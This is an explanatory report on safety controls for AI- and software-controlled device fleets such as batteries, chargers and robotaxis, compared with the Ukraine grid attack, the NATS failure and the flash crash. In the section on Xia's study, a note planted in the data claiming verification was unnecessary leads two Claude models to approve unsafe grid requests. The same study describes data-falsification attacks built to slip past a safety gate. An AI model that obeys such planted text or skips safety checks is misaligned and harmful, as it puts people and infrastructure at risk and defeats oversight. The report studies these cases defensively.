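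A cap on the total power an attacker can switch directly limits the damage. In Myrén and colleagues' model of the Swedish grid, each additional 1% of average generation that an attacker switches on lowers the minimum frequency by about 0.06 Hz, so halving the cap roughly halves the dip. The cap also has to limit the size of swings in demand, as well as how far demand moves from normal. Repeatedly switching devices so that demand moved between normal and 8% above it pushed the frequency up to 50.48 Hz. Switching between 8% above normal and 8% below it pushed the frequency up to 51.11 Hz, although demand stayed within 8% of normal in both cases.

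Operators can cap movement, for example by limiting how many of their robotaxis may enter one district. But an intruder who takes over the controller can remove any cap stored in it, so the cap needs to be stored elsewhere. And if several operators send vehicles into the same district at once, the total can exceed any single operator's cap.

### The safety gate

A *safety gate* is an independent check that can block a command before it reaches a device. It works out what the command would do, which a signature cannot show. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Sha set out in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

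*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design with three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers have to design the monitor's switching rule separately for each system.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle using the example of sorting a list. Suppose the fastest sorting program is too complicated to verify. A short, verified program can check whether the fast program's output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. The final list is then correct whatever the fast program does.

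Simplex rejects any command that might put a machine in a state its safe controller can't handle, and allows the rest. This check may be possible even when there is no way to tell whether a command is correct, which is often the case. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a second one that uses control rules developed for the Boeing 747. The main controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the older rules can manage.

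Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres a second and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre a second every second. Its stopping distance is 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres. A person stands 3.5 metres ahead, and the AI controller issues a command to continue at full speed for half a second. That would leave 2.5 metres, so the gate allows it. Another half second would leave only 1.5 metres, so the gate blocks the next command and the safe controller brakes. The robot stops half a metre from the person, even if the AI never detected anyone.

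#### What a gate costs and requires

A gate can be too cautious. If engineers could guarantee only half that braking power, the robot would need 4 metres to stop, and the gate would halt it whenever somebody came within 5 metres. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce this excess caution by choosing among several safe controllers as conditions change. Their system kept mobile robots safe when they deliberately introduced faults. They also warn that safety filters, which adjust commands instead of handing over control, can cause *chattering*, or rapid switching.

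According to Sha, the simple part must be safe from corruption by faults in the complex software, act in time, and keep working despite the faults its designers planned for. An AI agent that can edit the gate's settings breaks the first condition, however good the gate's calculations are.

*Shielding* applies the same idea to learned policies. A shield monitors the machine's surroundings and blocks actions that would break a formal safety rule, during both training and use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that the shield does not depend on the policy's inner workings, which is especially useful when nobody can interpret them. But the shield's designers need at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. For example, a self-driving car's shield will not stop it from driving onto a flooded road if the designers did not consider flooding.

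There is little evidence of shields being used on large fleets. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls shielding a "widely studied theoretical approach" and identifies only one available tool that builds shields for settings where outcomes are uncertain. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a monitor that calculates where a machine could end up next and hands control to a verified backup when necessary, but this is a research agenda.

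A gate on each device can also miss harm that devices cause only as a group, such as a traffic jam when every robotaxi picks the same detour. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses part of this problem by giving each member of a group its own shield, without a central checker. Some versions of the shields prevented all collisions in the paper's tests. Preventing traffic jams would need a rule about how the whole group uses the road.

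### When the agent and its checker share false evidence

In the warehouse example, suppose a faulty sensor places the person a metre too far away. The gate then allows another half second at full speed, so the robot starts braking too late and hits the person at 1 metre a second. The gate's rule was correct, but the gate used the same faulty measurement as the controller.

Adding more reviewers gives little protection against false data that they all rely on. If three AI agents review each command and each independently misses 10% of dangerous ones, all three will miss the same one about once in 1,000 times. But if false data makes 5% of dangerous commands look safe to every agent, all three will approve at least 5% of them, and so would thirty agents. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes collective approval of changes that AI agents make to cloud computing systems, but acknowledges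 that the assurance is probabilistic and depends on how well the reviewers are calibrated.

Xia's November 2026 study measures the problem on a simulated local power grid with 123 nodes and 26 solar systems. The operator has capped the solar systems' output because too much power raises the local voltage. A request to relax the caps is unsafe if it would take any voltage more than 5% above normal. All 1,654 requests in the test bring the voltage close to that limit.

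A conventional gate estimates the present voltages, uses a computer model of the grid to predict how much they will rise, and runs a statistical test for bad data. It works well when there is no attack. In the attack, an intruder falsifies the solar systems' readings through the cloud service that relays them. Few other instruments can be used to check those readings, so the false values barely affect the bad-data test. In a typical attack, the largest change to any reported voltage was about 0.5%.

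Near the limit, a change this small can be enough to make the gate approve an unsafe request. Suppose the true voltage is 4.4% above normal, the false estimate is 3.8%, and the request would add 1%. The gate calculates 4.8% and approves the request, but the real voltage rises to 5.4% above normal.

#### What the new gate checks

Xia's gate first runs the conventional check. If the request passes, the gate reads four household smart meters at the places where the request should raise the voltage most. These meters report through a separate channel. The gate adds the predicted rise to each reading and rejects the request if any total exceeds the limit. In the example above, a meter reading of 4.4% would reveal the danger.

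The gate then carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the measured change with the predicted one. This trial, like a staged rollout for a single command, can reveal errors in the model of the grid. If any check fails, the gate rejects the request and refers it to a human operator.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without attack |
|---|---|---|
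| Conventional, with bad-data test | 95% | 3% |
| Conventional, limit tightened by 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| Conventional, limit tightened by 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Conventional, asking the solar systems again | 94% | 3% |
| New gate, with smart meters and trial | 3.1% | 22% |

Tightening the limit helped only by blocking most of the useful requests. Asking the solar systems again barely helped because the intruder gave the same false answers.

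How a gate uses the extra readings also matters. When Xia fed the same four meter readings into the conventional estimate, the gate approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for a gate that checked the meters directly and had the same target for wrongly rejected requests. The estimate blended the true readings with the false ones and typically corrected only about a sixth of the error at the metered points.

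#### Attacks designed for the gate, and wrong records

Intruders who know about a gate can design an attack for it. At first, such attacks got 87% of unsafe requests past the new gate. The intruder reported that the solar systems were already near full output, which made the model predict too small a rise. Xia prevented this by calculating the rise from the operator's commands instead of the reported output. After the change, attacks designed for the new gate got 20% of unsafe requests through, while attacks designed for the conventional gate with the added meters got 78% through.

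Wrong records were harder to deal with, even without an intruder. A local grid has three supply lines, called phases, and the records sometimes list a solar installation on the wrong one. In these cases, the conventional gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the new gate approved 12%. The smart meters helped less because the same records are used to identify which phase each meter is on.

#### What AI agents did with the gate

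The tests above apply whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI makes the request. In separate simulations, Xia had three of Anthropic's Claude models decide on the requests. Without a gate, the models usually checked the smart meters on their own, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests under attack broke the voltage limit.

Two of the models became less cautious after Xia added a note to the data claiming that verification was unnecessary. Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests and Claude Sonnet 5.5 approved one, while Claude Opus 5.5 approved none. The new gate blocked all three approvals when Xia applied it to the models' decisions.

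In another test, the gate was an optional tool, which Haiku used in 93% of runs and Sonnet in 100%. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all of them were requests that the gate had wrongly approved. A compulsory gate may therefore add little for a careful agent, but it matters for a careless one. A simple program that never used the gate caused 72 violations when the gate was optional and none when it was compulsory, although it then got no requests approved.

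These results come from one simulated network and one family of AI models. The 22% rejection rate applies only to requests near the limit, and the meter check would almost never refuse other requests. Delay is a bigger obstacle for many fleets, because reading the smart meters takes minutes and the meter check would be too slow for a battery command that has to take effect within a second.

### On the device

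Limits built into a device can hold even if the controller, the network and the gate all fail. Halving a car's top speed cuts the energy of its worst collision by three quarters. Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting the grip strength of robots that care for elderly people and the speed of gardening robots. They also suggest leaving out arms, sensors and computing power that a robot does not need for its job. A physical limit is much stronger than a software setting, which an update can change. Neither kind of limit prevents harm that requires little speed or strength, such as a robot blocking an ambulance.

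A minimal risk condition covers what a device does when it loses its controller, but the right condition differs between devices. In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require that a home charger can still charge a car if the charger loses its network connection. A car that loses its driving software has to stop, which does more harm when many cars stop at once, as in the Wuhan outage.

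#### Randomised delay

The same British regulations require chargers to wait a random time, by default up to 600 seconds, before they start charging or change their rate. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts switch on in the same second, demand jumps by

100,000 × 7 kW = 700,000 kW = 700 MW

In the British simulations described earlier, this would take the grid's frequency just outside its normal range if there were no batteries to help. If each charger picks its own delay, the starts spread evenly over ten minutes, and demand rises by an average of

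700 MW / 600 s ≈ 1.2 MW per second

About 167 chargers start each second, though the number varies by chance, usually between about 154 and 180. The chargers don't need to communicate with one another, and the delay works the same way whether the trigger is a cheap tariff, a software fault or an intruder.

Random delays also make repeated switching less effective. In Myrén and colleagues' simulations, an attacker caused the largest swings by reversing the devices' demand about every eight seconds. If each device responded after its own delay of up to ten minutes, the reversals would largely cancel out.

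Even with the delay, demand is still 700 megawatts higher after ten minutes, and power stations have to supply it. The regulations let an owner cancel the delay, which hardly matters for one household, but they also allow a remote command to change its maximum length. Chargers must support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, so an operator could lower the average rise to about 0.4 megawatts a second. An intruder with the same access might shorten the delay for every charger and then switch them all on.

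The delay is also off while a charger provides certain grid-balancing services that need a fast response. The fleets most useful to the grid in an emergency can therefore also disturb it fastest. A cap on how much power may respond at once would limit this risk without slowing each device.

### RAND's restrictions on robots

Vermeer and colleagues give a longer list of possible restrictions on mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones. They present these as examples whose practical difficulties would need careful thought, and several involve a trade-off that depends heavily on the type of device.

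One proposed safeguard would allow software updates only when a robot is at rest and connected by cable to an authorised charging station. According to RAND, this would ensure that robots received regular updates and urgent security fixes, stop updates from causing faults while a robot is working, and make it harder to install malicious software. This is reasonable for robots that return to such a station every day. A bad update would spread over the course of a day instead of within minutes, which gives the manufacturer time to withdraw it.

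The rule would slow repairs. If robots return once a day at random times, a repair takes 12 hours on average to reach each one, whereas an over-the-air update could reach all of them within minutes. A robot whose nearest authorised station was at a dealer might wait months. Extending the rule to home batteries would probably require a technician to visit each house. A cable requirement would also have delayed any part of DJI's repair that had to be installed on the vacuums themselves.

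Another item would ban wireless reception except from authorised sources, such as an encrypted channel for a human controller. This would stop strangers from contacting a robot directly. It would not have prevented the DJI incident, because the flaw was in the manufacturer's server, which any such rule would have to authorise. A strict ban would also cut off robots that rely on outside computers for maps or AI.

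RAND would also require robots to have receivers for several kinds of safety signal. One would warn robots to keep away from places such as oil refineries, another would let authorised people steer a malfunctioning robot away from danger, and a third would trigger a safe shutdown. These signals would be valuable in an emergency, but each gives outsiders another way to command the robot. Someone who copied a keep-away signal could clear delivery robots from a street or trap them in a corner.

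RAND's list would also ban artificial general intelligence from robot controllers and permit only specialised AI. Inspectors would need a test to tell the two apart, and there is no agreed test. RAND would still let a general AI help create the specialised controller, but under a separate rule on the list, a person would have to authorise and supervise any such work.

Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, restrictions that would reduce the risk without economic loss, because the mobility and dexterity that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. They expect some manufacturers to follow the wording of a ban while avoiding its purpose, and they doubt that inspectors could check millions of machines. Limits on speed and strength look the easiest to justify, because robots can do many jobs within them and inspectors can measure them.

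### After a failure

Selective shutdown stops the affected devices and leaves the rest running. Zografopoulos and colleagues argue that designers should assume intruders already control part of a network and build the rest to keep working at a reduced level. For example, controls in a small local grid could disconnect a compromised section before a disturbance spreads.

Affected devices are hard to find because, as Myrén and colleagues point out, they may be scattered over a large area, with each contributing only a small part of an attack. Suppose intruders control 1,000 of 100,000 batteries, and a test misclassifies 2% of devices. It correctly identifies 980 of the hijacked batteries but also flags 1,980 healthy ones, so two thirds of the batteries shut down are healthy. Shutting down healthy home batteries does little harm, but for robotaxis carrying passengers, it might be better to stop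 all the cars running the faulty software version, if investigators know which version that is.

Operators can rehearse a shutdown on a *digital twin*, a detailed computer copy of the network. Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that the twin then becomes a valuable target. An intruder who altered it could make a dangerous response look safe.

Manual recovery works even when all the software has failed, as long as people can reach the devices and know what to do. In that situation, a local switch, a printed procedure and a clean backup may matter more than any AI defence. The Polish heat and power plant had staff who could restore its controllers, but a fleet spread over 100,000 homes has no staff on site. Operators can prepare by keeping spare parts and designing devices that owners can safely reset themselves.

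### Why an off switch is hard to design

Turning every device off as a last resort can itself cause harm. A warehouse robot can usually halt where it stands, but a car on a freeway needs somewhere to pull over, and a drone needs somewhere to land. Vermeer and colleagues propose that a malfunctioning robot's first priority should be to avoid people, followed by avoiding critical infrastructure and then moving to a safe area. If a drone has no safe place to land, it should crash where it will not kill anyone or destroy anything vital.

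Switching off a whole fleet of home batteries during a heat wave would remove hundreds of megawatts when the grid needs them. Suddenly stopping a fleet of chargers would have the opposite effect, leaving the grid with too much power. Stopping either fleet gradually would protect the grid but give a malicious controller several more minutes to act.

A universal switch also creates a new common cause of failure, because anyone who steals its key or triggers the switch by mistake can stop every device at once. Electricity meters already pose this problem. Myrén and colleagues cite a warning that attackers could misuse remote commands to disconnect millions of smart meters.

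Dividing a fleet into zones, each with its own key to the switch, limits how many devices a thief can stop with one stolen key. Suppose a single key controls the whole fleet and has a 1% chance of being stolen each year. If the operator divides the fleet into 20 equal zones and each key carries the same 1% risk, the chance that at least one key is stolen rises to about 18% a year. The average share of the fleet at risk stays at 1%, but a thief with one key can stop only a twentieth of the devices. The chance of losing all 20 keys is negligible if the thefts are independent, but they will not be independent if the operator stores the keys on one server.

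More keys make a real emergency harder to handle, because the operator has to use all 20 to stop the whole fleet. Requiring two people to approve each stop also prevents some mistakes and thefts, but the stop fails if either person cannot be reached. The best balance depends on whether a false shutdown or a delayed one would do more harm. For home batteries, a false shutdown during a heat wave may be worse than a few minutes' delay, but if a fleet of heavy vehicles has started to hit people, more people could die with every minute of delay.

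## Comparison with other infrastructure-control risks

Grid control rooms, air traffic control and automated trading also let a few people or programs control large systems remotely. All three have failed badly, and investigators have published much more about those failures than anyone has about the Wuhan outage. AI played no part in the three events below. People opened the switches themselves in the Ukrainian grid failure, an ordinary program stopped in the British air traffic control failure, and the program that helped set off the 2010 US stock market crash followed a fixed rule.

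### Ukraine's electricity companies, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power in parts of Ukraine after months of preparation. Employees at three regional distribution companies had opened emailed documents containing malicious software, which the intruders used to steal passwords. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the electricity industry security centre E-ISAC and the training institute SANS, estimates that the intruders had access for more than six months. The three companies used different control systems, and the intruders learned to operate all of them.

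That afternoon the attackers took over the operators' workstations and opened circuit breakers at 27 or more substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The three attacks came within 30 minutes of one another, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* describes an operator watching the cursor open breakers that staff were trying to close.

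The intruders also tried to slow the recovery. They corrupted the devices that passed commands to the substations, erased workstations, scheduled the companies' backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. The companies could no longer close the breakers remotely, so crews drove to the substations and closed them by hand. E&E News reports that Soviet-era manual controls let them restore power within six hours, and SANS reports that one company had reconnected all its customers by 6:56 p.m.

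E-ISAC and SANS rate the national effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because few of the country's customers lost power and the outages lasted only hours. But the affected companies were still working under constraints when CISA published its account two months later.

Recovery was quick partly because each substation served so many customers. Dividing 225,000 customers by 27 substations gives about 8,300 each, so one crew could restore power to a small town. E-ISAC and SANS suspect the true number of substations was higher, which would lower the average. Other countries may find manual recovery harder. An expert told FCW (2016) that adding manual controls widely could be costly and that the skills to use them had become less common.

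### Britain's flight plans, August 2023

NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, uses a program to work out which part of each flight's route crosses British airspace. On 28 August 2023 it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes the failure that followed.

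The program looked for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace. It rejected two candidates that a European system had added, because they were not in the airline's original plan. It then tried Deauville in France, whose code is DVL, and found that code in the original plan, where it referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore seemed to leave British airspace long before entering it.

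The program disconnected itself to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. A backup in a separate room, with its own power supply, took over. It ran the same software and received the same plan, so it disconnected too. Both systems were down within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

Staff could type in about 60 flight plans an hour, whereas the program typically handled 800 in a busy period. Controllers also had four hours of stored flight data, which gave NATS time to reduce traffic before the data became unreliable. By 1 p.m. it was allowing only 30 flights an hour. Nobody reported a safety incident directly caused by the failure, but it affected more than 700,000 people, including about 300,000 with cancelled flights, according to Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*. The review put the likely cost at £75 million to £100 million.

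The on-call engineer took an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart, which nobody could do remotely. The restart didn't solve the problem, because the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue and shut the program down whenever the program reconnected. More than four hours passed before NATS asked the manufacturer for help. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

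The program had already processed more than 15 million plans without the problem occurring. By a standard statistical rule, that record shows with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than once in 5 million plans, or about once every 260 days at 800 plans an hour. NATS had specified how the program should handle duplicate codes, but the manufacturer missed this during programming and neither company's tests caught the omission.

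### The flash crash of May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track an index of large American companies and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. It used a program set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the program sold faster when volume rose. If volume rose eightfold, such a program would sell eight times as fast, even if the extra trading came from people trying to leave the market.

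In the Flash Crash, the price fell by 5.1% in 13 minutes. By then buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) found that high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last offers before slower traders could.

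The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to place new orders, and the price rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Many individual shares kept falling after the pause. In 20 minutes, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those at the start. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion of market value, but most prices had recovered by 3:08 p.m.

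American exchanges had been able to halt the whole market since 1988, but the fall in the flash crash was too small to trigger a halt, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. In June 2010 regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any covered share whose price moved by 10% in five minutes. The pause applied in every American market at once, according to an investor bulletin from the SEC, the US securities regulator.

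The exchanges proposed a replacement in April 2011, according to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019). Under this "limit up-limit down" system, nobody can trade a share outside a price band that moves with recent prices. Nazareth's *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (2012) reports that the SEC approved the system on 31 May 2012, along with changes to the market-wide halts. The first market-wide halt now comes after a 7% fall instead of 10%.

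### The four systems compared

The power grid and air traffic control have both had worse accidents than the two described above, so the last row of the table also includes those worse accidents.

| | Grid control rooms | Air traffic control | Automated trading | Device fleets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many points must fail? | One control room for a local blackout; three in Ukraine | One program and its identical backup | One large order, if buyers are scarce | One shared service, update or model |
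| How fast does harm spread? | Minutes | Seconds for the software, hours for passengers | Minutes | Seconds for a broadcast command, minutes to hours for traffic jams |
| Who is on site? | Staff in the control room, but often nobody at substations | Controllers, and pilots in the aircraft | Staff who are too slow to check each trade | Nobody ready to take over |
| Does manual operation remain? | Often, at the substation | Yes, at under a tenth of normal capacity for flight plans | Barely, though exchanges can halt trading | Sometimes; owners can switch off batteries and staff can fetch cars |
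| Who is licensed? | Usually the company; in North America, staff who run the high-voltage grid also need a certificate | The company and each controller | Firms and many traders; in the US, also some designers of trading programs | Robotaxi companies in some places, but rarely the people who run the fleet controller |
| What did the worst events do? | Attack: 225,000 customers lost power (2015). Accident: about 50 million people did (North America, 2003) | Software: disrupted 700,000 people's travel (2023). Human error, with equipment out of service: a collision killed 71 (Überlingen, 2002) | Briefly erased $1 trillion (2010) | Stopped at least 100 robotaxis (Wuhan, 2026); no known deaths |

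The fleets' better record in the last row is weak evidence that they are safer, because they are much younger and smaller than the other systems.

### Where fleets are worse

Fleets compare worst on recovery. If *N* devices each need a visit of *h* hours and the operator has *T* technicians, the repairs take

*N* × *h* / *T*

hours. Suppose a bad update disables 10,000 home batteries, each needs one hour including travel, and the company has 50 technicians. The work takes 10,000 × 1 / 50 = 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour days. The average household waits about twelve and a half days. If nobody is home for one visit in five, the technicians need 12,500 visits and a little over 31 days.

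In Ukraine, by contrast, 27 one-hour visits would have taken the same 50 technicians an average of less than an hour each, ignoring longer journeys. Each visit to a home battery helps only one household.

Doubling the number of technicians would cut the 25 days to 12.5. If 90% of the batteries could recover without a visit, the original 50 technicians would finish in 2.5 days. Remote recovery therefore matters much more than extra technicians, as long as it still works after the failure. In Ukraine the intruders deliberately destroyed the means of remote recovery, and in the CrowdStrike failure many computers could not use it.

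Fleets may also have less time before harm begins. When NATS lost its flight-planning program, aircraft still had pilots, and controllers had up to four hours of data. A robotaxi that loses its driving software has only seconds, though a car charger can keep working from a schedule stored in advance.

### Where fleets are better

A fleet can lose many devices and keep most of its capacity. If 10,000 of Sunrun's 120,000 batteries in California stopped working, the fleet would lose about 8% of its batteries, and the homes would still get electricity from the grid. By contrast, NATS lost more than 90% of its capacity to process flight plans when a single program and its backup stopped.

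The operator also does not have to repair every device at once. Someone with a broken robot vacuum can sweep the floor for a month, and a robotaxi company can send another car. In the example above, technicians could start with households that depend on their battery for medical equipment and leave the rest for later. An electricity company cannot leave a substation off for weeks, even if it has others.

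This advantage is much smaller in a common-cause failure. If all 120,000 batteries stop together, none is left to replace the others.

### What fleets can learn from the older systems

#### Automatic halts

A trading halt helps because it gives buyers time to return and prices time to settle. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices, as they did after the flash crash. Robotaxi operators can't undo a collision, and if they stop the whole fleet, the traffic jam grows for as long as the cars stay still.

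The closest equivalent for a fleet is a halt on new commands. If a controller suddenly sends far more commands than usual, or thousands of devices change their power use together, a separate program could block further commands for a few minutes while the devices carry on with their last safe instructions. This would usually be harmless for home batteries and chargers, but it would work less well for vehicles that need frequent instructions.

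The old American market-wide halt required a larger fall than the one that came, and a fleet's halt could also have too high a threshold. If it required 10% of a 4,000-car fleet to stop, 300 stopped cars would not trigger it, even if they were all in one district. Regulators also paused trading in a share on every market at once so that trading could not move elsewhere. Similarly, if several companies' batteries respond to the same price, pausing one company's fleet may not be enough.

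#### Limits on one workstation

E-ISAC and SANS recommend letting each workstation control only part of a grid, so that someone who took over a workstation controlling the breakers in the east, for example, could not open those in the west. Fleet operators could divide their devices in the same way at little cost, but an intruder who could send commands directly to the devices would bypass the limit. Varied software may give little protection against a patient intruder, since the attack on the Ukrainian companies succeeded despite their different control systems.

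#### Licensed people

Air traffic controllers hold personal licences because one controller's decisions can endanger hundreds of people. A remote assistant in a robotaxi fleet usually affects one car, so requiring every assistant to hold a similar licence would be hard to justify. The case is stronger for licensing the person who can suspend the service or approve an update for every car. The American rule for designers of trading programs is probably a better model than the controller's licence, because it covers people whose work can cause harm long after they finish it.

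Licences also have limits. In Britain, the controllers kept aircraft safe, but only engineers and the manufacturer could restart the flight-planning program. In Ukraine, trained operators were at their screens but could not intervene.

#### Investigations

Public investigation is the easiest safeguard to transfer because it does not depend on how the machines work. The two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) less than five months after the crash. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority's *NATS August 2023 failure review* lists an interim report in March 2024 and a final report that November, nearly 15 months after the failure. Both inquiries showed other companies what to fix. Eight months after the Wuhan outage, other robotaxi companies still had no published explanation of the cause to learn from.

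Investigators need records that survive the event. Kirilenko and colleagues could reconstruct the crash because they had a record of every E-mini trade, including the time to the second and the accounts involved. In Ukraine, the American team behind CISA's account relied on interviews and could not independently review the technical evidence. A fleet operator could keep a copy of every command outside the fleet controller, where an intruder or a hurried reset could not erase it.

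#### Full manual backup

Keeping enough staff to run everything by hand would not work well for networks of unattended devices, and even air traffic control has largely given it up. NATS estimated that replacing 80% of the program's capacity would take about 200 extra staff in the busiest seven months of the year, at £10.75 million annually. Even if those staff prevented the entire loss from a failure costing £75 million to £100 million, they would justify their expense only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. The review agreed that neither safety nor cost justified such a large backup. It did recommend better engineering cover at busy times, which would be a more realistic aim for fleet operators too.

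### A new kind of risk, or ordinary control at more sites

Older infrastructure already has the properties that lead some people to consider these fleets a new kind of risk: large numbers, shared software, remote commands and no staff on site. Substations have worked by remote control with nobody present for decades, and the backup at NATS failed because it shared the main program's software. Smart electricity meters combine all four properties. Utilities have installed tens of millions of them and can often disconnect them remotely.

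Dragos argues that grid engineers still need to control substations remotely a decade after the Ukrainian attack, so they have to make remote control safer. On this view, fleet operators face an old problem and can use the same remedies.

One test of the claim is whether established industrial practice would have prevented the known incidents. Ownership checks would have prevented the DJI incident, and new passwords would have prevented much of the damage at the Polish farms. In San Francisco, a plan for a surge in requests and an earlier suspension would probably have shortened the robotaxi jam. No cause has been published for the Wuhan incident, so it can't be used as evidence for or against the claim.

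Hidden instructions to an AI assistant, as in the calendar experiment, are the clearest exception, because many of the usual controls would miss them. Faults in learned driving models are a partial exception, because they are harder to find than faults in ordinary code. But people can miss faults in ordinary code too, as NATS and the manufacturer of its system did even though they could read the program.

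The evidence therefore favours the view that today's fleets are mostly ordinary industrial control at far more sites. The risk is still not small, because more sites take longer to restore. Driving to 27 substations takes a few hours, but repairing devices in 10,000 homes would take weeks. A company that copied the Ukrainian recovery plan would discover this only after its devices had stopped.

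## Rules in force and the case for specific oversight

Britain is close to passing the clearest rule yet for whole fleets of devices. It would place cybersecurity duties on any load controller, with or without AI, that can command 300 megawatts or more of smart appliances, equivalent to about 43,000 home chargers of 7 kilowatts each. This is *fleet-level oversight*, meaning rules that apply because of what a fleet can do in total, regardless of what each device can do alone. Most other laws on these machines apply to one product, one type of vehicle or one use of AI.

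### Britain's 300-megawatt rule

British law sets no cybersecurity requirements for load controllers. They follow voluntary codes, which the energy department (DESNZ) and the National Cyber Security Centre think are unlikely to be enough in the long term. DESNZ's *Large Load Controllers* (2026), a consultation that ran from 23 June to 1 September, explains how a new regulatory regime would work. The government wants households and businesses to be able to shift 10 to 12 gigawatts of electricity demand by 2030, up from 2.5 in 2023, so load controllers would control much more of this demand than they do now.

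The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add load control to the essential services, such as transport, water and health, covered by Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018. According to the UK government's factsheet *Large load controllers*, updated in March 2026, a company that reached the threshold would come under the regulations and have three months to notify the regulator.

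The threshold is based on how much power a company could switch, regardless of how much it normally does. The company adds up the manufacturer's stated maximum power for every relevant appliance it controls in Great Britain. Electric cars, chargers, electric heating and batteries all count, whether in homes, shops or factories. An operator with more than 6,000 public chargers of 50 kilowatts would exceed the threshold.

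This method overstates how much load most companies can switch at a given moment. If a fifth of the 43,000 home chargers have a car drawing power, switching them all off removes 60 megawatts, not 300. DESNZ accepts this but prefers a figure that every company calculates in the same way. There is also a security argument for the method, because an intruder can choose when to attack and could pick a time when a cheap night tariff may have most of the cars charging at once.

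Even 300 megawatts is less than half the sudden rise that took Britain's grid frequency out of its normal range in the simulations described earlier. DESNZ chose the figure with the grid operator, NESO, assuming that the grid might already be in difficulty when the attack came.

#### What a company would have to do

A load controller above the threshold would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect its systems and limit the effects of an incident. It would also send a yearly assessment to Ofgem, the energy regulator, which would judge the assessment against 14 principles, including controlling who can log in, detecting intruders and planning for recovery. Large load controllers would have until the end of 2029 to reach their target levels, which are not legally binding in themselves. DESNZ shares these levels only by email because they are sensitive, so the public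 cannot judge how strict they are.

Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that, under new rules, a regulated company would have to give a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72. The company would also have to report serious security breaches that had not yet disrupted the service. A summary by the law firm Hunton, *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025), reports that the Bill brings in penalties linked to a company's turnover.

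The government's factsheet probably overstates the benefit of these reports. In its hypothetical example, malware disables a company that manages 500 megawatts, and demand drops suddenly. The factsheet suggests that early notification could have allowed faster intervention and avoided widespread disconnections. But grid frequency changes within seconds, and the first notice may come a day later. Reports can help other companies fix the same vulnerability before intruders reach them, but during the event the grid depends on its reserves and on any limits the company has already built into its controller.

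#### What the rule leaves out

Companies below the 300-megawatt threshold that manage appliances in homes and small businesses would still need an Ofgem licence, but with lighter security conditions. The government has not yet decided whether to regulate operators of public chargers below the threshold.

Software updates are a bigger gap. The rule would not cover a manufacturer that only sends updates to appliances, even though DESNZ lists tampered updates among the risks. DESNZ expects load controllers to manage this risk through their supply chains, and the Bill would let regulators designate critical suppliers and regulate them directly. How well this works will depend on whether regulators use that power before something goes wrong, for example on a foreign charger manufacturer.

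Companies that only send appliances prices or weather forecasts would also be out of scope, unless they configure how the appliances respond. An error in such data could still make many controllers switch at the same time.

The duties also concern the security of computer systems. A company could meet them and still let an optimiser sell every household's emergency reserve, because the system running it may be secure. The rule is much better suited to dealing with intruders like those in Poland than with a controller that has a badly chosen objective.

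#### Progress of the Bill and its new clause on AI

The government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025, and it had reached the House of Lords by June 2026, according to the list of versions in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take the Bill up again on 7 December. In its consultation, DESNZ expects the law to be in force around autumn 2027, but elsewhere in the document it expects the full regime in 2028 at the earliest, because the details need further legislation.

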